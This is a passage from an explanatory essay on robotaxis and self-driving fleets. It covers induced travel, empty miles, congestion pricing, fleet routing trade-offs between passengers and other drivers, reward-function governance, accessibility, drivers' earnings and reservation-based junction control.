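People may have saved up outings for the week they had a free chauffeur. The participants were also volunteers, and a human driver is not quite the same as an empty car. On the other hand, a week or two is too short for anyone to move house or take a job further away, which could increase travel further. The exact figures are therefore weak, but the increase is large enough that even a substantial correction would probably not eliminate it. Even a quarter of the 60 per cent increase would outweigh the fuel saving from perfectly smoothed traffic.

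### Cars that drive around to avoid parking

A car that can drive itself does not have to park where its owner gets out. In *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (2019), Adam Millard-Ball modelled what privately owned self-driving cars would do in central San Francisco. Each car could pay to park, look for a free space further away, go home or keep driving around. He estimated that driving around slowly would cost about 50 cents an hour. At that rate, keeping the car moving during a three-hour visit would cost the owner about $1.50, compared with $15 in a car park that charges $5 an hour.

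Most of the cost of cruising depends on distance, so the cheapest way for a car to pass the time is to move as slowly as possible. If many cars do this, they slow one another down and make cruising cheaper still. Using a model, Millard-Ball estimated that 2,000 such cars could slow traffic in the centre to less than 2 miles an hour, and that vehicle travel to, from and within dense city centres could more than double.

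This model describes what owners would have reason to do if cities kept their present charges, which they may not. Robotaxis have less reason to cruise, because a company would rather send an idle car to its next passenger or charge its battery. But they too must wait somewhere, and if parking is expensive and driving is nearly free, some will keep driving while they wait.

### Empty miles and the journeys that robotaxis replace

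Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles in California, according to the state data that Hubbard analysed. The effect on traffic also depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. Suppose a robotaxi carries someone 4 miles and drives another 4 miles empty:

| What the passenger would otherwise have done | Vehicle miles avoided | Net vehicle miles added |
|---|---|---|
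| Taken a ride with a human driver (40% empty miles) | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Driven their own car | 4 | 4 |
| Taken a bus, cycled, walked or stayed at home | 0 | 8 |

None of these reduces traffic. A passenger who would have driven might also have circled for a parking space, which would narrow the second gap a little. Robotaxis could reduce total driving if people sold their cars and then travelled less because each ride cost money. But while selling a car frees a parking space immediately, it frees road space only if the household drives less.

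Public data on robotaxis show how far the cars drive and how many people they carry, but not what those people would have done instead. The closest evidence comes from app-booked rides with human drivers. In *Disruptive Transportation*, a 2017 survey of seven American metropolitan areas, Regina Clewlow and Gouri Mishra estimated that 49 to 61 per cent of these rides replaced walking, cycling or public transport, or would not have happened at all. If half of all robotaxi passengers would otherwise have driven and the other half fall into the last row of the table, each 4-mile ride adds an average of 6 vehicle miles.

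In *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (2019), Gregory Erhardt and colleagues studied how app-based rides affected traffic in San Francisco. Time lost to traffic delays rose by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2016, and they used a model to estimate that it would have risen by 22 per cent without those rides. Today's robotaxis may mostly take passengers from the same app-based services, in which case they would add much less congestion than those services did. Their effect should grow if fares fall far enough to compete with the bus.

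The delay that empty cars cause depends on where and when they drive, as well as how much. A car returning to its depot at three in the morning delays almost nobody, but one circling a station at rush hour can hold up a bus with fifty people aboard.

### Private cars, robotaxis and shared rides

Private ownership of self-driving cars looks worst for congestion. It reduces the burden of travel time the most, lets owners send empty cars on errands, and gives them a reason to avoid parking. Owners also pay nothing for the delays they cause others. If the cars burn petrol, emissions would rise with the mileage.

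Robotaxis that carry one passenger at a time can reduce emissions while adding to congestion. Waymo's cars are electric. Suppose an electric car causes a third as much carbon dioxide per mile as a petrol car. A robotaxi that drives 8 miles to deliver a 4-mile ride then causes a third less than the passenger's own petrol car would have, but drives twice as far. If the passenger would have taken the bus, both emissions and traffic go up. As private cars become electric too, the robotaxi will lose its emissions advantage because it still drives the extra empty miles.

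Shared robotaxi rides reduce traffic compared with private cars only if the fleet also cuts its empty miles. Suppose two strangers who each want to go 4 miles share a car on a 5-mile route. If half the car's miles are empty, it drives 10 miles in total. Two separate robotaxi rides would take 16 miles at the same rate of empty driving, and two private cars would take 8. The shared ride adds less traffic than the private cars only if fewer than 37.5 per cent of its miles are empty.

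*Urban Mobility System Upgrade*, a 2015 report by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, simulated replacing Lisbon's cars and buses with self-driving fleets. Total car mileage rose by about 6 per cent when passengers shared rides and the metro kept running, and by nearly 90 per cent when each car carried one passenger or party at a time and there was no metro. Part of this difference is due to the metro rather than to ride-sharing. The smaller increase also depends on passengers accepting strangers and detours, which many may refuse when a private ride costs only a little more.

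### Which remedies would reduce traffic?

Charging for road use can reduce traffic. Stockholm introduced a charge for driving into or out of its centre in 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Maria Börjesson and colleagues found in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that the effect lasted.

A charge for crossing a boundary suits robotaxis poorly, however. A commuter pays 9 dollars for one visit to the centre. A robotaxi that is charged 9 dollars a day, enters in the morning and carries 20 passengers before it leaves pays 45 cents per passenger, and it can circle between rides without paying more. Millard-Ball instead proposes charging vehicles both for the time they spend on the street, parked or moving, and for the distance they drive. The time charge removes the incentive to crawl around the block, because a slow car pays for every extra minute.

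A charge can target only the miles that cars drive empty. In the earlier example of the 12-dollar trip, at the lower cost of time, the trip is worth 2 dollars more to the passenger than it costs. Suppose the car drives 4 miles with the passenger and 4 empty, and the company adds any charge to the fare. A charge of 60 cents per empty mile raises the fare by 2.40 dollars, so the person stays at home. If better dispatching cuts the empty distance to 2 miles, the charge falls to 1.20 dollars. The person then takes the trip, and the car drives 6 miles instead of 8.

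A charge of 30 cents on every mile would also add 2.40 dollars at first, but cutting those 2 empty miles would save the company only 60 cents, half as much as under the charge on empty miles. The charge on empty miles therefore gives companies a stronger incentive to improve dispatch. But it does nothing about congestion from cars carrying one passenger each, and companies could avoid some of it by refusing passengers who are far from the nearest car. Private owners could avoid it by riding along on errands that the car could have done alone.

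Occupancy rules have a similar weakness. If a city required robotaxis to carry a passenger for at least 60 per cent of their miles, a company could comply by cutting empty driving, but it could also offer cheap rides to people who would have walked, which would add to traffic. The rule would be hardest to meet in the morning rush, when most people travel towards the centre and the cars have to go back out, often empty, for the next passengers. Lanes reserved for vehicles with several people aboard are more promising, because they reward sharing directly and keep buses moving. Banning empty private cars from the busiest streets would be simple and would stop the worst of the cruising, though cameras or the cars' own records would have to show whether anyone was inside.

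The best main remedy is a charge on time and distance that rises in busy places at busy hours and applies to every vehicle, including those with human drivers. A person driving alone takes up as much road as a robotaxi with one passenger. Charging only robotaxis would push some passengers back into cars driven by people, and Waymo's record suggests that those crash more often. An extra charge on empty miles in the centre makes sense on top, since it gives companies a stronger reason to place their cars well. (Whether the money should also pay for roads is a separate question.)

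The charge should start before the fleets grow much larger, when it can still prevent some of the traffic. If it starts after people have chosen homes and jobs on the assumption that a long ride is little burden, it will penalize them for decisions they can't easily reverse.

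## Who gains and who loses when a company chooses the routes?

A company that chooses routes for thousands of cars affects other people's travel times and which streets carry the traffic, even if the number of trips stays the same. In simulations, the company's passengers tend to save a little time while other drivers lose a little. Residents of quiet streets could be harmed much more. Most of the harm seen so far came from navigation apps, so the case against self-driving fleets rests mainly on models and argument.

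### Two roads into town

The economist Arthur Pigou described the basic conflict in 1920. In a modern version of his example, two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half the drivers use it and an hour if they all do.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so drivers who choose for themselves all take it, and everyone's trip takes an hour. Traffic engineers call this a user equilibrium because no single driver can save time by switching roads.

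If a controller sends half the drivers each way, those on the narrow road take 30 minutes, those on the wide road still take an hour, and the average falls to 45 minutes. No other split does better, since the average time in hours is *x*² + (1 − *x*), which is lowest when *x* is one half. Engineers call this the system optimum. Drivers don't reach it on their own because someone who joins the narrow road considers only their own *x*-hour trip, not the total of *x* hours they add to everyone else's trips.

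Nobody's trip takes longer at the optimum than at the equilibrium. But anyone on the wide road could save nearly 30 minutes by switching, so the split won't last unless somebody enforces it or makes the wide road worth taking.

### Who should take the slow road?

Regular commuters could take turns using the wide road. If each person used it every other day, everyone would average 45 minutes. Taking turns doesn't help someone who makes the trip only once, and it gives a midwife on her way to a birth the same priority as a man collecting a parcel.

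A toll on the narrow road would let drivers choose their own route. If the toll equalled the value of 30 minutes of a driver's time, both roads would be equally attractive and the traffic could divide evenly. Drivers would be no better off until the city spent the money, but sharing it equally among them would give each the equivalent of 15 minutes. However, people put different prices on their time, partly because some have much less money, so the poorest drivers would probably end up on the wide road every day.

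A robotaxi company could offer a lower fare for taking a slower route. That seems fair if passengers know what they are agreeing to. It would be wrong to send some passengers the slow way without telling them, because they would lose time for other people's benefit without having agreed to it.

Empty cars are the best ones to send on the slower route. If a tenth of the vehicles in the example are empty robotaxis and all of them take the wide road, the narrow road takes 54 minutes. Everyone else saves 6 minutes, and no passenger loses any time. Waymo's cars drive many miles empty, so there may be real scope for this. But the company would lose some earning time and has little reason to do it unprompted.

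### What a fleet does to other drivers

Suppose one company runs 40 per cent of the cars in Pigou's example, and the human drivers all stay on the narrow road. The average times in minutes then depend on what the company's software minimises:

| What the software minimises | The fleet | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car's own time | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The fleet's total time | 54 | 48 | 50.4 |
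| Everyone's total time | 60 | 36 | 45.6 |

A company that minimises its fleet's total travel time sends half its cars by the wide road, because otherwise they would slow one another down. Human drivers gain the most from this, although the company does not take their time into account. To minimise everyone's total time, the company would have to send its whole fleet by the wide road. Its passengers would then arrive 24 minutes later than human drivers, so a company would be unlikely to do this voluntarily.

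Human drivers fare worse when they are worse at finding the quickest road. In *Social impact of CAVs*, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 drivers who chose between two routes each day, learning from their own past trips. After 200 days, a centrally controlled fleet replaced some of them. A small fleet that minimised its own travel time moved onto the quicker route, and the remaining human drivers' trips became longer. Their imprecise choices had probably left spare room on that route, which the fleet used up. A large fleet improved travel times for both groups, as in Pigou's example, though the gap between the fastest and slowest trips widened.

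Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, used the street networks of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. Each self-driving car learned its route by reinforcement learning, with the reward

*r* = −*e* − *βm*

Here *e* is the car's own travel time and *m* is the delay it causes everyone else. To find *m*, the researchers ran the day again without that car and compared the other vehicles' times. The weight *β* sets how much the car cares. With self-driving cars making up 40 per cent of the traffic in Ingolstadt, travel times changed as follows from the days before they arrived:

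| Weight on other people's delay (*β*) | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.7% | −3.7% | −0.5% |
| 0.1 | +1.1% | −3.8% | −0.9% |
| 0.2 | about +1.0% | about −2.5% | about −0.4% |

On a 20-minute trip, the selfish cars delayed each human driver by about 20 seconds and saved each passenger about 45 seconds. No driver would notice the delay, but the same people would lose the time every day. Giving other people's delay a small weight in the cars' route choices reduced the human drivers' loss by about a third. Psarou and colleagues add that this also benefited the self-driving cars, but the improvement was 0.05 percentage points, and results varied by about 0.7 points between runs. The human drivers' choices stayed fixed after the fleet arrived, whereas real drivers would adapt and might recover some of the lost time.

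The simulation also shows how a company could concentrate delays on a few of its own passengers. Calculating *m* for every car takes millions of extra simulations, so the researchers did so for only the 10 per cent of cars whose routes mattered most. Those cars ended up 0.2 per cent slower than before, while the rest of the fleet was 4.2 per cent faster.

Averages for a whole city also hide differences between places. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) reports a related simulation in which human drivers in some parts of the network lost time, while those in other parts gained time or saw no noticeable change.

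### What navigation apps did to residential streets

The closest real-world evidence comes from navigation apps such as Waze and Google Maps. In December 2017, Lisa Foderaro reported in The New York Times that Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, planned to close about 60 streets to outsiders at rush hour because apps were sending bridge traffic through them. The ban began in January 2018, and a judge overturned it later that year.

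*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists the usual complaints: noise, fumes, damage to roads not built for heavy traffic, danger outside schools and jams that block the way to hospitals. It relies on press reports, which are good evidence that residents suffered and officials acted. But these reports can't establish how much of the traffic the apps caused, because some drivers have always looked for short cuts when main roads are jammed.

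In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome, using routes from several commercial services. As more drivers followed the recommendations, traffic mostly moved towards highways and main roads. These make up about 6 per cent of the network, but their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18 to 36 per cent in Florence and from 10 to 26 per cent in Milan. When all drivers followed the recommendations, they used up to 14 per cent fewer stretches of road than when none did.

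This doesn't refute the complaints from Leonia. Cornacchia and colleagues deliberately requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and didn't account for the crashes or closures that make side streets attractive. Apps may well keep drivers on main roads most days but send many of them down side streets when there is a crash or closure.

The same simulations suggest that route advice meant to help each driver can stop helping the city as more drivers follow it. In Rome, emissions fell when a minority of drivers followed the advice, but when everyone did, four of the six services raised emissions by up to 9 per cent. Even a service designed to save fuel lost some of its benefit when too many drivers used it.

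A self-driving fleet has already caused the residents' problem on a small scale. In October 2021, people living on a dead-end block in San Francisco told the television station KPIX that Waymo's test cars kept driving in and turning round, as many as 50 times a day. Waymo replied that its cars were obeying the rules of the road, and mentioned restrictions on a nearby street that the city had closed to through traffic. Those restrictions may have kept the cars off that street by sending them to the dead-end block.

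Drivers may ignore a route that an app recommends, but a robotaxi company can make every car in its fleet follow the route it chooses. That control makes it easier to reach the system optimum, the set of routes that minimizes total travel time. It also makes a bad choice of route more disruptive to a city's traffic.

### How a company comes to define good driving

Somebody must choose the score that a fleet's routing software maximises, and Gilbert builds a political argument on this. He starts from the reward hypothesis, an idea in reinforcement learning that pursuing any well-specified goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. He accepts that this works for many tasks, but nobody has written down such a number for driving, and people may also disagree about what should count.

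His example is a car that arrives on time without crashing but sometimes runs over plastic and glass, in streets where many homeless people live. Engineers could send the car through cleaner streets, improve its perception or strengthen the chassis. The company could also press the city to clean the streets or move the homeless people elsewhere. Each solution gives a different answer to the question of who should adapt to whom. The score can't be used to settle that question, because the score itself depends on the answer.

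Gilbert connects this to the economist Ronald Coase's view that a firm can often organise work more cheaply in-house than by dealing with outsiders. A fleet company could similarly settle public disputes internally. If residents complained about traffic, an engineer could add a penalty for their street to the routing software, and the city council would never discuss what the street is for.

Gilbert sees two ways in which a company's technical choices can give it power over the road. One is reward shaping, which normally means adding intermediate rewards, such as a small reward for every block nearer the destination, so that a system learns faster. Done properly, this doesn't change which behaviour scores best, but somebody must already have decided what "best" means. Hitting a pothole, cutting in front of someone and killing someone are different kinds of wrong, which society handles through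 road repairs, disapproval and criminal law. A reward function puts all three on one scale. If one company's cars did most of the driving in a city, its scale would become the city's standard of good driving. Gilbert compares this to a monopoly.

The other is information shaping, which restricts the signals the system learns from. At a four-way stop, a car might use only the distance to other vehicles and ignore eye contact, hand gestures, horns and shouting. That simplifies the learning, but people who rely on those signals have to change their habits, as pedestrians did for the first cars. In 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Ng similarly proposed asking people to be lawful and considerate instead of building software for every odd thing they might do. Road agencies may also have to change signs and markings to suit the company's sensors. Gilbert compares this to a monopsony, a market with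 only one buyer, because agencies and manufacturers would all work to one company's specifications.

The monopoly comparison is a useful warning, but it doesn't describe any city now. Waymo and Tesla compete in Austin, and human drivers still do most of the driving everywhere. The monopsony comparison is weaker, since a company that gets a city to repaint its junctions isn't buying anything. Gilbert also calls this regulatory capture, which fits better. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, 2022) makes a more concrete prediction, that a fleet might learn to block other drivers from merging into certain lanes in the name of keeping those lanes safe, but it doesn't report a fleet that has done this.

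### Access to good food and exposure to exhaust

Gilbert wants engineers to measure more of what their routes do to a city. He suggests doing this with proxy metrics, which stand in for social goals that nobody can measure directly.

One proxy metric concerns food. Some neighbourhoods have plenty of fast food but no good grocer nearby. Gilbert assumes that a household will choose the better food if the trip takes only a little longer than the trip to the nearest poor option:

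*t*(good) − *t*(poor) < *c*

Here *t* is the travel time under the software's routing, and *c* is the extra time people will tolerate. The metric rises with the number of households that meet this condition. Suppose a family lives 5 minutes from a burger restaurant and 14 minutes from a supermarket, and will travel up to 8 extra minutes to reach the supermarket. The gap is 9 minutes, so they buy burgers. If a better route cuts the supermarket trip to 12 minutes, the gap falls to 7 minutes and they go to the supermarket.

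But the software would get the same score by making the trip to the burger restaurant 2 minutes longer. The family would lose time, and the company would report an improvement in public health. Gilbert recognizes this danger and admits that people may call the metric paternalistic, but he doesn't think that is a reason to abandon it. Counting the households within, say, 12 minutes of a good grocer would remove the incentive to slow anyone down.

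Easier trips also might not change what people eat. In *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality* (2019), Hunt Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving poorer American households the same products and prices as richer ones would close only about a tenth of the gap in how healthily the two groups eat. A fleet could therefore do well on the metric and have little effect on health, though shorter trips to the shops would still be worth having.

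The other metric concerns exhaust. For each second of driving, the software adds up 1/*d*² over everyone nearby, where *d* is a person's distance from the exhaust pipe. Someone 10 metres away counts four times as much as someone 20 metres away. A car that minimises this total will avoid crowded places.

Suppose a company can send its 10,000 cars a day along either an avenue with 200 residents or a quiet street with 20. All the residents live equally close to the road, and both routes take the same time.

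| How the fleet divides its cars | Cars passing each avenue resident | Cars passing each quiet-street resident | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the avenue | 10,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Half on each | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,100,000 |
| All on the quiet street | 0 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

Total exposure to exhaust is lowest when every car takes the quiet street. Software that minimises this total keeps sending cars there, because the ten-thousandth car adds no more to it than the first. The twenty people who live there then breathe all the exhaust because they have few neighbours.

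Whether that is unfair depends partly on how polluted each street's air already is. If the avenue also carries thousands of lorries that nobody can reroute, diverting cars to the quiet street narrows the gap in exposure between the two streets' residents, but if the quiet street runs beside a refinery, it widens the gap. The metric is the same in both cases because it counts only the exhaust from the car being routed. A limit on each resident's total exposure would deal with both cases, much as a limit on each person's risk does in a planner.

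The metric would also score every route zero for an electric fleet such as Waymo's, which has no exhaust. But the cars would still make noise, shed tyre dust and endanger children on the quiet street.

Gilbert replies to such objections that somebody will make these trade-offs anyway. When he discusses which shops the routes favour, he points out that without a collective decision the result will be arbitrary or a private company will choose it. This is a good argument for measuring the effects and publishing them, but a weaker one for putting the metrics straight into a reward function, where software will exploit whatever they leave out. A city could publish the metrics for a few years first and learn where they mislead.

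### Can competition or road pricing protect other people?

Passengers who dislike a company's routes can switch to a rival, but the residents of the quiet street have no such option because they aren't customers. Competition may also make the routes worse for traffic. Suppose self-driving fleets carry all the traffic in Pigou's example, and each company minimises its own total time. The average trip takes 45 minutes with a single company, about 47 with two equal rivals and 55 with ten. A smaller company bears less of the delay that its cars cause, so it has less reason to keep them off the narrow road. This doesn't make a monopoly desirable, since a single company could raise fares and would still have no reason to care about residents.

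Road pricing is a stronger alternative to Gilbert's approach. If a company has to pay for the delay its cars cause outside its own fleet, even a selfish company has a reason to spread them out, and nobody needs to inspect its reward function. Even a charge on time and distance would provide part of this incentive.

A charge for pollution or noise is harder to get right. Suppose the city charges a tenth of a cent for each resident a car passes. Each trip then costs the company 20 cents on the avenue and 2 cents on the quiet street, so every company chooses the quiet street, which is the same unfair result the metric produced. If the city paid the money to the residents, each would get 10 dollars a day, and some might gladly accept. Others would rather let their children play outside, and a majority of their neighbours shouldn't be able to accept the money on their behalf. For such streets,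 a cap on through traffic, a barrier or a banned turn is simpler and also restrains human drivers.

Human drivers already cause most of these harms. Gilbert concedes that few of the problems he discusses are new, and says the change is that a fleet operator can control them centrally. That is a reason to expect more of the operator than of one driver, though anyone who follows a navigation app into Leonia makes the same noise as a robotaxi would. Even in San Francisco, self-driving cars make up far less of the traffic than the 40 per cent in the Ingolstadt simulation, so cities have time to make rules before the predicted losses become large.

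### Common carriage, audits and open interfaces

Gilbert would treat a fleet as a common carrier once its service area passes a certain size. A common carrier, such as a railway or a telephone company, must serve everyone on fair and equal terms. A public commission would limit the harm the fleet may cause, and the company would be liable for damage beyond those limits. Gilbert expects that fleets will have to become public utilities or answer to public officials (*Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022).

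The duty to serve everyone equally would help passengers, but the people on the quiet street need the limits, which could be as simple as a maximum number of a company's cars per hour on each residential street. A commission could set these limits without first agreeing on a complete definition of good driving, which it would probably never do.

Outside auditors would check what the company's software optimises and which signals it ignores. Gilbert and his co-authors also propose "Reward Reports", running records in which a company explains what its system is learning to do, whom this affects and what has changed since the last version. These would help an investigator understand why traffic shifted after an update. Auditors would also need data on where the cars went, because they can't tell from a written goal how it affects particular streets.

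*Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) describes a fleet's aim with two weights, one on human drivers' travel time and one on the fleet's own. A selfish fleet has weights of 0 and 1, and a fleet that minimises everyone's time has 1 and 1. Weights of −1 and 1 describe a fleet that tries to slow other people down while it speeds up. An auditor with data on a fleet's routes could look for the pair that best explains them and compare it with the aim the company claims. Several pairs might fit equally well on uncongested roads, where the interests of the fleet and human drivers rarely conflict.

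Gilbert's open interfaces would let other services and public agencies exchange data with a dominant fleet. A small minibus company could then connect its trips with the fleet's, and the city could auction or license access to particular neighbourhoods. Companies will object that their maps and routing methods are trade secrets. Alvarez León's *Counter-Mapping the Spaces of Autonomous Driving* offers a precedent, the American "right to repair" campaign. Carmakers once kept repair data from independent garages. Massachusetts then passed a law requiring access, and the carmakers agreed to provide the data nationwide, starting with 2018 models.

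The precedent has limits, as Alvarez León recognises. Repair codes describe a machine, whereas a self-driving car's data also describe the people and places it passes. A record of individual trips could reveal who visits a clinic or a mosque. Counts of cars by street and hour would be enough to enforce a cap, and they would reveal far less if the company combined the figures for streets where it makes few trips.

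### The passenger's claim to choose

A passenger may have good reasons to prefer a route that the software ranks lower. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, argues that this issue is more serious with self-driving cars than with navigation apps, because a driver can ignore an app's advice while a self-driving car carries out its own plan. He also recognises that handing over the choice can increase a person's freedom. Someone who doesn't know the city can reach a hospital without worrying about a wrong turn, and can spend the trip on something they care about more.

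A company might choose routes that serve somebody other than the passenger. It could send passengers past shops that pay for the exposure, or along roads where cameras collect data about them. Fossa describes these as risks and doesn't report any company doing either. He considers letting passengers set preferences in advance, but doubts that settings can capture what people want. Someone might usually avoid a neighbourhood she considers unsafe, but want the quickest way through it in an emergency.

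Fossa also sees a conflict between passengers' freedom to choose and central traffic management, which works less well if every passenger can overrule it. In Pigou's example, if everyone chooses freely, all the drivers go back to the narrow road and spend an hour on it. Fossa does not settle how to weigh passengers' freedom against traffic management, and his discussion assumes that people own their cars.

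How much say a robotaxi passenger has over the route should depend on whose interests the choice conflicts with. The passenger's choice should always take priority over the company's advertising income. It should not override a cap on traffic past a school or on a quiet street, because the extra traffic burdens other people. In cases between these, a passenger could take a faster road by paying for the delay this causes others. The app could show two or three permitted routes with their times and fares before the trip, and let the passenger switch on the way. If a detour earns the company money, the app should say so and let the passenger refuse it at no extra cost.

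## Who gets the service, and who goes first at a junction?

Robotaxi companies choose which neighbourhoods to serve and which vehicles to buy, and their choices leave out many people, most clearly people who have to stay in their wheelchairs to travel. If cars one day book slots to cross junctions that have no traffic lights, somebody will have to decide which vehicles go first. Selling priority would favour rich people, while a simple queue would treat a full bus the same as a car with one passenger.

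### Where the cars go and what a ride costs

Waymo covers only part of each of its 14 cities (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14*, 2026). Early critics in Los Angeles complained that it served Beverly Hills, Santa Monica and Century City, which already had public transport, but not South and East Los Angeles. Waymo often redraws its boundaries, so this may no longer be true. Little published research compares current service areas with income, race and bus services.

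A map of the service area could mislead, because a household inside the boundary may still wait a long time if the company keeps its idle cars near busier streets. A better measure would be the share of households in each income group that can get a car within ten minutes at a fare they can afford. Researchers should also compare each ride with the same trip by bus, because cutting a 70-minute bus journey to 25 minutes helps someone far more than cutting a 20-minute one to 12.

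Robotaxi rides have cost more than rides with human drivers. In spring 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that an average ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 with Waymo, $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. A blog report, *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), gives a gap of 10 to 27 per cent and slightly longer waits. Passengers don't have to tip a robotaxi, which narrows the gap, but the fare is still several times that of a bus.

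Lower fares might not be enough to win over poorer passengers. In a survey that KPBS (2026) reported, people with lower incomes were less inclined to use driverless cars and strongly concerned about economic harm.

The goal planners set also affects who benefits. *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (2025) models a public transport network redesigned around shared self-driving rides. Without an equity goal, the redesign let every income group reach more jobs, and wealthy suburbs with few buses gained considerably. With an equity goal, the poorest group gained most, but high-income groups could reach fewer jobs within 45 minutes. A private company has no reason to choose an equity goal unless a city pays for it or makes it a condition of the permit.

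### Wheelchair users, blind passengers and older people

Waymo offers wheelchair-accessible vehicles with human drivers to people who cannot use its self-driving cars, according to Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*. This gets some people to their destination but doesn't give them the privacy or independence that the company advertises to everyone else.

Robotaxis could make travel harder for wheelchair users by taking business from taxis. In Washington, D.C., taxis provided more than 166,000 wheelchair-accessible rides in 2025, about 96 per cent of the city's total, according to NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*. If taxi companies lost enough other passengers to robotaxis, they might cut the vehicles that provide these rides. Waymo told NOTUS that it was assessing how to provide accessible vehicles in the city. American law forbids private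 companies to discriminate against disabled people but doesn't require them to provide wheelchair-accessible cars.

In March 2026 San Diego's accessibility board asked the city to require a fully accessible alternative from the first day of Waymo's service, describing existing access to such vehicles as severely limited and unreliable (San Diego AAB, 2026). A company that launches first and adds accessible vehicles later has less reason to hurry. Disability Rights Oregon's *Statement on Waymo Driverless Cars in Portland* also calls for guaranteed access, and for cars that reliably recognise wheelchair users at crossings.

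Nevada has allowed Tesla 5,000 vehicles and Aviari, an Uber subsidiary, 1,000, while questions about wheelchair access remain open. A critic told News From The States that she had found no evidence that Aviari's cars would carry complex power wheelchairs. Companies could add ramps most easily to vehicles designed as robotaxis, such as Waymo's Ojai, a four-seat minivan described in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026).

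The benefit is clearer for blind passengers, because a robotaxi has no driver who can refuse a guide dog. The US Justice Department has sued Uber over its treatment of passengers with service animals. But a blind passenger still has to find the car and understand its instructions. Jeffer Mangels' *DOJ Lawsuit Against Uber Explained*, a law firm's analysis, lists both pick-up points and instructions among the unresolved questions. Many older people could also travel without asking relatives for a lift, though someone who needs help on the steps may be worse off without a driver.

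The benefits of self-driving cars for people who have difficulty driving have been promoted much more than they have been measured. Waymo (2026) quotes the head of Epilepsy Foundation Texas, who calls its cars a transformational step for people whose conditions limit their driving. In a study with two partner organisations, Waymo (2026) found that reported stress fell from 86 to 43 per cent when young interns could commute in its cars. The interns may have felt less stressed for other reasons, and the result doesn't show what blind or older people gain. A better study would count how many medical appointments and social visits people made before and after the service arrived, and how often they failed to find the car.

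### Drivers' earnings

Robotaxis threaten drivers' incomes, but the drop in earnings so far has other causes too. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) covers app-based drivers in Chicago from 2018 to 2023. Their earnings surged in early 2021 and later fell in real terms, before robotaxis could have been responsible.

If a full-time driver gives 20 rides a day, Waymo's roughly 51,000 daily rides in California are a day's work for about 2,550 drivers. The actual job loss is smaller than this rough estimate, because some passengers would otherwise have taken the bus or stayed at home, and fleets also employ cleaners and remote staff.

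For *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues interviewed four lorry drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers between December 2019 and March 2020. Almost all thought automation was at least ten years away, although Waymo opened its driverless service to the public later in 2020. None of the drivers had seriously considered another career, and they rejected experts' view that their work was too unsatisfying to protect. Nine interviews can't represent a whole occupation, but they show why an offer of retraining may not seem fair to someone who likes their job.

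Passengers and companies get most of the benefits, while drivers bear much of the cost. A city could put a levy on robotaxi rides and use it to support drivers who lose work. One dollar a ride would raise about 18.6 million dollars a year in California, or about 7,300 dollars for each of those 2,550 drivers. That would pay for training but wouldn't replace a wage.

### How cars reserve a junction

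A traffic light gives a whole line of vehicles permission to move. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, proposed letting each self-driving car book its own space and time instead. As a car approaches, it sends its expected arrival time, speed, size and ability to brake and accelerate. A computer at the junction, the intersection manager, checks whether the car can cross safely. It then confirms the booking, rejects it or makes a counter-offer. A car without a booking must stay out of the junction.

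Dresner (2008) explains in *Extended Thesis Abstract for Doctoral Mentoring Program* that under the simplest policy, first come, first served, the manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles. Suppose a northbound car has booked one tile from 3.0 to 3.4 seconds from now. If an eastbound car requests the same tile at 3.2 seconds, the manager rejects the request, and the car slows slightly and requests 3.6 seconds instead. Neither car has to stop. If a message gets lost, the car waits longer but doesn't enter the junction without permission.

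In Dresner and Stone's simulations, cars lost much less time under the policy than at traffic lights or stop signs. But in *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (2016), Michael Levin and colleagues found cases in which the policy caused more delay than traffic lights, partly because it let cars from side streets interrupt a busy main road.

### Three vehicles, four rules

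A rich commuter is travelling alone to an ordinary day at the office. A bus is carrying 50 people, and a worker alone in a third vehicle is late for a shift. Their paths cross, and each needs the junction for five seconds. The commuter's car sends its request first, then the bus, then the worker's car. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Under first come, first served, vehicles cross in the order their requests arrive. The worker waits ten seconds because the request from the worker's vehicle arrived last. Wealth doesn't affect the order, but neither does urgency or the number of people aboard.

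An auction gives the slots to the highest bidders. In the best-known version, from Vasirani and Ossowski's *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), cars send bids with their requests. The commuter bids 60 cents, the worker 20 and the bus company 10, so the bus goes last. If each bus passenger could add 2 cents, the bus's total bid would be $1.10 and it would go first.

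*Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019) replaces money with credits called "karma". Drivers spend karma to go first and earn it by giving way, so wealth gives them no advantage. The worker bids 6 credits, while the commuter bids 2 because she is saving most of hers for a more urgent day. The bus has hundreds of junctions to cross, so it bids only 1 and goes last again.

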